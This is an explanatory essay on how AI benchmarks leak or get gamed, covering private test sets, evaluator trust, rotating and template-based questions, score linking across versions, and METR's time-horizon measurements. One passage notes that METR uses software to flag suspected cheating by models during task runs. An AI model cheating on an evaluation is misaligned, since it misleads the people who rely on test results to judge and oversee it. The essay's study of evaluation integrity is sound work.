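Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests are more exposed than human exams, where a test-taker leaves remembering only a few of the questions. To test a commercial model through its API, the interface that outside software uses, an evaluator has to send the developer the full text of every question. The developer's server may store that text, and staff may later collect stored prompts for training, perhaps without knowing that some came from a test.

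The evaluator keeps the answer key, which limits the damage, but a developer could still pay experts or use a stronger model to answer the questions. Tests for agents reveal more, because the model also receives files and tools, and a developer could rebuild much of the task from those.

Kaggle's researchers count a test as leaked once anyone sends it to a model, so under their rule a hidden test would be usable only once per developer. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, comes close to this rule by blocking models that may have been exposed to its questions before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a less drastic precaution. For its private tasks, METR needs a provider that offers "zero data retention", a promise not to store what it receives. The evaluator has to trust that promise unless it can run the model on its own computers.

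Information about test data can also leak in ways unrelated to servers. Sculley and colleagues recall a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes in which a few teams found and used a research paper that described the hidden test data with summary statistics and a graph. In another contest, the organisers shuffled two groups of data with the same random seed, so the order of one group revealed information about the other.

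Even if a test's questions never leak, developers can learn about them from their scores. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) explains that contests like Kaggle's keep a second hidden set for the final ranking because people can overfit to a hidden test knowing only whether they did better than before. The Ladder and the reusable holdout also limit how much developers can learn from their scores. Most private AI leaderboards could easily add a second hidden set for final rankings, though they would need to replace it once developers had seen a few rounds of results from it.

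### Trusting an evaluator nobody can check

The US standards agency NIST has tested face-recognition software on secret photographs for many years. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs all of it on the same photographs under the same conditions, so developers don't receive the photographs for testing. NIST often keeps them secret after a test, but it publishes detailed results, including how often a program mistakes two people for the same person and whether it makes more errors with some demographic groups. Truong and colleagues call this the gold standard for face recognition and attribute much of its success to NIST having no commercial stake in the results.

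The way face-recognition programs are tested would be hard to copy for language models. Face recognition has an undisputed right answer, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Companies are also far more reluctant to hand over the weights of a leading language model than a face-recognition program.

Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards hide their questions in much the same way, but the evaluator is a company that sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues worry that the tasks it sells might resemble the tasks it tests with, which would give its clients an advantage even if nobody had leaked a question. They offer no evidence that this has happened, and SEAL's published methods and outside endorsements count in its favour. But outsiders cannot rule it out, because they can neither repeat the test nor see which questions a model got wrong. They even disagree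 about SEAL's update schedule, which Truong and colleagues describe as irregular and Wohnig and colleagues list as continuous.

The dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, concerned OpenAI's access to them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

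The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed from those in the announcement, so this result does not show that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the problems. But that promise would still have allowed OpenAI to use them to choose between versions of a model or to improve its prompts.

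A small unseen set is also a weak check. Suppose a model solves 25% of the problems and the evaluator holds back 50 out of 300. The difference between its scores on the seen and unseen problems has a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points,

so only a gap of about 13 points or more would be convincing. An evaluator that wants to catch a developer with an inflation of 5 points needs far more than 50 hidden problems.

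### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues try to get the protection of secrecy while requiring less trust. They propose hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches, and the method for combining results into a score. The design is an account of what the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that it does.

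Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential and has supervisors watch the candidates. It also publishes detailed information on what the test covers and why, and on how well scores predict college grades, including for different demographic groups. Outside specialists check the questions and the consistency of scores from one sitting to the next. An admissions officer can therefore judge whether the SAT is useful without seeing any live questions.

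AI evaluators could easily publish specifications, but they would find it much harder to match the evidence about college grades, because colleges record grades for every student anyway. For a coding benchmark, the nearest equivalent might be the share of a model's fixes that project maintainers accept, which METR had to pay people to find out.

Hiding the scoring method as well seems to go too far. Truong and colleagues argue for it because Chatbot Arena's public formula gives developers a fixed target. But outsiders could then no longer check the scoring weights for bias, and hiding the weights helps most when developers are risk-averse, which AI companies may not be.

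Wohnig and colleagues propose a safeguard for part of the trust problem. Before a test, the evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of each question and answer, a short code that anyone can compute from the text but that doesn't reveal it. After the test, the evaluator reveals a random selection of the questions and answers. If someone has changed even a comma, the text no longer matches its published hash. Their prototype, PeerBench, would also run every model in the same sealed environment, retire a fixed share of questions each round, and never reuse published questions for scoring.

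Hashes can prove that an evaluator did not swap the questions after seeing the results, but they can't reveal whether the questions were biased from the start or whether the evaluator leaked them. PeerBench relies on a network of reviewers, whose reputations are at stake, to guard against both problems. No one has tested whether enough qualified people would do this work. Wohnig and colleagues present PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks, which researchers would keep using for everyday comparisons.

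### Replacing the questions on a schedule

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a general benchmark whose questions change over time. It began with 18 tasks in six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Many questions come from recent material such as mathematics competitions, news articles and film synopses, and all have answers that a program can check. The team plans to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, so the whole test would be replaced in about six months. It keeps new questions private for a month before publishing them.

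*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that the leaderboard covered 21 datasets in seven categories by May 2026. It repeats the planned schedule but includes no check of whether the team has kept to it.

White and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.997 between the original version and the first update, and again between the first and second updates. But consecutive versions shared most of their questions, so the rankings could hardly have changed much, whatever the models had memorised. The first update added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. Ranking the models on the 132 new questions alone would have been a stronger check.

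Average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. If every question counted equally and the surviving questions were of average difficulty, the new ones must have been about 5 points harder than average for these models. White and colleagues prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks, so they take the fall as a sign that the benchmark is getting harder, as they intended. But leaks of the older questions would have produced the same fall.

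A developer that retrains often can still learn much of a test like this one. If it needs a month to turn new data into a release, about four-sixths of the questions at any time have been public long enough to be in the training data. A model that would score 60% on unseen questions would score about 87% overall if it had learned the answers to all of those. Comparing its scores on the private and public questions could reveal this, but the private sixth of a 1,000-question test has only about 167 questions. At 60% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4 points, so a moderate leak could go unnoticed. The new questions may also all be of one kind, as the 132 were all mathematics, and the evaluator then needs other models' scores to tell whether they are simply harder.

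LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues launched in 2024, handles leaks more directly. It collects problems from programming-contest websites and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can test a model using only problems published after its training data ended. In early results, a DeepSeek coding model's scores fell sharply on problems published from September 2023 onwards.

Other researchers had seen similar drops in scores on problems from the contest site Codeforces. Truong and colleagues cite an informal test from 2023 in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The sample is tiny, but chance could hardly produce such a split. Differences in difficulty might explain some of it, but they would not explain another finding, mentioned by White and colleagues, that scores on the older problems rose with the number of times a problem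 appeared on GitHub.

Selecting problems by date leaves few to test on when companies release models every few months. To compare two models fairly, the evaluator can use only problems newer than both sets of training data. If the contests yield 30 suitable problems a month and the newer model's data ended three months ago, the evaluator has 90 problems, and a score of 50% has a standard error of 5.3 points. Waiting for more problems would reduce the noise, but a successor to one of the models may come out in the meantime.

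Fresh questions also don't prevent developers from training models on a fixed type of task. In one LiveBench task, a program inserts typing errors into the abstract of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them. White and colleagues note that tasks like this are very quick to renew. Because the questions are so easy to generate, a developer can also make a million of them for training. Questions are quick to replace mainly when the task is mechanical, and mechanical tasks are also the easiest to practise.

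Publishing retired questions helps people trust a benchmark. Abacus.AI, which sponsored LiveBench, has had its own model on the leaderboard, and anyone who suspects favouritism can check the old questions and answers.

### When each round collects the last model's mistakes

Some benchmark builders go further and look for questions that current models get wrong. In a dynamic benchmark, people write or find examples that fool the best model available. Developers then add these examples to the training data, build a better model, and repeat the cycle. In principle, this could continue until no mistakes are left.

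In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt examined that hope mathematically and proved that models improve at first but that progress can stall after only three rounds. Each round adds examples that particular earlier models got wrong. A new model can do well on the growing collection and still make mistakes on ordinary cases, because its errors are spread too thinly over the collection for training to remove them. They also analysed an arrangement in which several rounds of collection and training feed into one another, which guarantees more progress but is considerably more complicated to run.

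Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose a model answers 98% of yes/no questions correctly, and the people who label the questions are wrong 1% of the time. The model will disagree with the label on 1.98% of questions because the model is wrong, and on 0.98% because the label is wrong. A third of the "mistakes" that people collect are then labelling errors. When the model's accuracy reaches 99.5%, the share rises to two-thirds, and a developer that trains on the collection is mostly teaching the model errors.

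The theorem describes a worst-case limit for schemes that search for a model's mistakes and feed them back into training. The limit does not carry over to LiveBench, which mostly replaces questions by age and takes them from outside sources. It comes closer to applying when a team removes questions that are easy for current models.

Choosing questions that particular models fail also distorts comparisons. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, for keeping only questions that five chosen models had all failed. For example, six equally good models might each be able to answer 20 of 100 candidate questions, with the five chosen models answering the same 20 and the sixth a different 20. Removing the questions that the five can answer leaves 80, on which they score zero and the sixth scores 25%, so the sixth wrongly appears to be a major advance.

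### Random draws and templates

An evaluator with a large secret pool can draw a new test from it each time. Suppose it draws 500 questions every month from a pool of 5,000, and a developer stores everything its servers receive. After one draw the developer has seen 10% of the pool, and after twelve it has seen

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

The pool helps for a while, but for less time than its size suggests. This calculation covers leaked questions, whereas Truong and colleagues' leakage bound covers what developers learn about the kinds of task an evaluator favours. Developers can learn those preferences much sooner.

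Drawing questions at random also adds noise. If two models each have an accuracy of about 70% and take separate 500-question tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.9 points. If they take the same test, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error is 1.4 points. An evaluator should therefore use one draw for all models in a round. It should also refuse repeat entries, since a developer who could try five draws and publish the best score would gain about 2.4 points on average from luck alone.

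A template lets an evaluator write one question and get thousands. Take this one: a workshop makes *a* chairs a day, *c*% of them are faulty, and it sells the rest for *b* euros each; how much does it earn in *d* days? With 50 possible values for each letter there are 6.25 million versions. Memorising the answer to one is useless for the others. But every version has the same solution,

a × b × d × (1 − c/100),

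and a model that has learned this formula can answer all of them without being able to solve any other problem about a workshop.

Several LiveBench tasks work on this principle. In one, a program generates logic puzzles about a few people standing in a line, and the model has to use a list of clues to work out who eats or does what. White and colleagues built this program on an existing public generator. A developer can run the same generator and, because it also produces the right answers, use the puzzles for reinforcement learning. The wide choice of numbers protects against memorisation, which is only one of the four routes.

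Templates have been more useful for detecting when old test questions have leaked into training data. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on copies of the MATH test, and these models lost their advantage once the numbers in the problems changed. White and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some leading models did worse on MATH problems with altered numbers. White and colleagues object that the altered problems never get harder and still closely resemble material that models have probably trained on.

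Generated material can also contain accidental clues. Sculley and colleagues describe a contest to find artificial "alien" signals hidden in real radio recordings. The organisers had matched the averages carefully but computed the artificial signals with less numerical precision than the real ones. A program that detected this tiny difference would have scored well without recognising any signal.

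An evaluator can reduce these problems by keeping some templates secret and comparing scores on the secret and public ones, a method similar to audit questions. It then has to write new templates as the old ones become known, so using templates saves much less work.

### Linking scores across changing tests

When the questions change, a score of 70% in January and 70% in July may mean different things. School examiners deal with this by putting some of the same questions into both versions. Suppose two AI models take different versions of a test that have 100 questions in common:

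| | January version | July version | The 100 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | not tested | 60% |
| Newer model | not tested | 70% | 75% |

The newer model is better, because it did better on the shared questions. The improvement is easiest to express in odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers. On the shared questions, the older model's odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and the newer model's are 75/25 = 3, twice as high. If the same ratio holds for the rest of the test, the newer model's odds on the January version would be 2 × 70/30 = 4.67, a score of about 82%, which is 12 points higher than the older model's. By the same reasoning, the older model would have scored about 54% on the July version. The two models' actual scores were equal because July's questions were harder.

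With only 100 shared questions, though, the estimate of 82% has a 95% interval from about 72% to 90%, if the two models' chance errors are unrelated. More shared questions would narrow the interval but would also give developers more old questions to learn.

Leaks do particular harm here. If the newer model scored 75% on the shared questions by memorising some of them, but would have scored 70% otherwise, its estimated score on the January version should have been 78%. The evaluator would also conclude that the July version was harder than it was, and adjust every other model's July score upwards. Errors from leaks add up over a long chain of versions because they go in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

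An evaluator can do without shared questions by running old models on the new test. LiveBench does this every month with 40 to 50 models and about 200 questions, which produces up to 10,000 answers and which White and colleagues consider easily affordable. But they keep only about two versions from each model family on the leaderboard, so the oldest comparisons are lost. Companies also withdraw models. When METR (2026) extended its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured, partly because some were no longer available.

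The Epoch Capabilities Index links whole benchmarks in a similar way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise. In the simplest form,

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

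A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This works even if no model has been tested on every benchmark. If some models were tested on an old benchmark and an intermediate one, and others on the intermediate one and a new one, the intermediate benchmark connects the two groups.

On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 3 and the best model starts at 50%. The best model would score 86% a year later and 97% the year after that, leaving little room to tell strong models apart. The index can keep rising only if someone has built a harder benchmark by then and tested overlapping sets of models on both.

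In simulations, the method reliably detected a doubling of the speed of progress within two to three months. It would also register an acceleration if developers suddenly began to train harder for benchmarks in general, because putting scores on one scale does not remove any inflation they contain. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that models can be optimised for particular benchmarks without improving overall, that estimates depend on how evaluators run the models, and that a single number oversimplifies what a model can do.

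### Running out of hard tasks

All these designs need new tasks that the best models cannot yet do, and METR's experience shows how quickly such tasks can run out. To calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails.

METR enlarged its task set by 34% in January 2026 to get tighter estimates, especially for the longest tasks. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the resulting confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May, after measuring an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

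New tasks of this kind are expensive because METR measures how long they take people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them, and uses the average time of those who succeed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at four months. At that rate, a set of tasks that goes up to 16 hours would need to go up to 128 hours a year later to keep up with the models. Paying three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 20 tasks would cost $96,000 if the tasks took 16 hours and $768,000 if they took 128, not counting the cost of writing them.

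Testing a model takes time too. METR first chooses a scaffold using a small separate set of tasks, to avoid tuning it to the main set. It then runs each task in the main set six times, about 1,000 runs in all. Software flags suspected cheating, and several people check the flagged runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is a large part of the time before a model is replaced, since its successor may be only a couple of months away.

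The human times are themselves uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for this. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task looks shorter than it is when only successful attempts count. An error as large as the usual difference between people would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore a better guide to the speed of progress than to whether a model has passed a particular number of hours, which is what a limit would require. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

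In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Models still did worse at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. For example, they fell short of human performance when scoring philosophical arguments.

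Open-ended tasks are harder to practise for because they have no automatic grader that a developer could train against. Evaluators therefore need people to judge the results, which costs more and makes it difficult for another laboratory to repeat the test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, nevertheless welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

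One of METR's tasks tested whether AI models could design evaluations, which would make new tests cheaper to produce. METR's researchers scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful.
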